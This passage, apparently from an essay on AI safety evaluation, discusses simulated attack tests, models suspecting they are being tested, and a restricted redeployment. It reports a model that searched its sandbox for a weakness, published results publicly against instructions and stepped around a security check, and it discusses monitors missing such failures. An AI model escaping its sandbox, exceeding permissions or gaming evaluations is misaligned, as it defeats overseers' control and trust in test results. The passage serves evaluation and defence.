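| Model | Attempted the last stage | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
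| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra concluded more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both conclusions at different points.

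These beliefs can bias the results in either direction. The test may overstate the danger if a model attacks more readily than it would outside the simulation because it thinks nothing is real, or understate it if a model holds back because it thinks somebody is testing its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected such a test far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine.

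The same doubt applies to developers' own figures. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The Institute's 89% comes from a different simulator and does not show that Astra recognised OpenAI's, so an assessor should ask how often it did.

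Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% that OpenAI measured in its internal traffic. If a model said this in 24% of simulated sessions and 0.76% of real ones, and 1 session in 1,000 were simulated, only about 3% of these statements would be correct. In the other 97%, the model would be acting on real systems while treating them as simulated. I therefore agree with Järviniemi and colleagues that evaluators should count harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model claimed to know that it was in a simulation.

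### OpenAI's restricted redeployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The model can work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given employees limited, monitored access to it. In one task, a user told it to post its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

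OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines the session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. To test these safeguards, OpenAI repeated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The repetitions could not reproduce every failure, because the model does not always act the same way and the reconstructions were imperfect. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

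Monitored use tested the real sandbox, including weaknesses its builders didn't know about. A model that imitates tools can't reliably predict how a sandbox would respond to an attack nobody has tried before. Monitored use also let the model work until it stopped on its own, whereas OpenAI's chat forecasts end after one reply. It can also show how people respond to the monitor. If employees get too many false alarms, they may approve every interrupted session without reading it, which testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

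The clean weeks are harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not report how many sessions they covered. Suppose there were n sessions and the monitor detects a share d of serious circumventions. With no detections, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3/(n × d).

For 3,000 sessions and a perfect monitor, that is 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses half of the cases, it is 1 in 500. Monitors can catch a much smaller share of some failures. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If a monitor catches almost no failures of this kind, even a million clean sessions are weak evidence of how often they happen.

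Employees of an AI company also differ from the public. They may give the model harder tasks, but they know what it is and whom to contact when it misbehaves. As with the shuttle, a successful first stage supports a somewhat larger second one, but not a release to everyone.

The developer also cannot undo everything that happens in a monitored release. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published, but other people had already seen and built on them. Those results described a useful method for training small language models, but if they had been customers' records, closing the page would not have made them private again. Before granting access, the developer should therefore remove permissions whose misuse it could not reverse, and stage known violations to measure how many the monitor catches.
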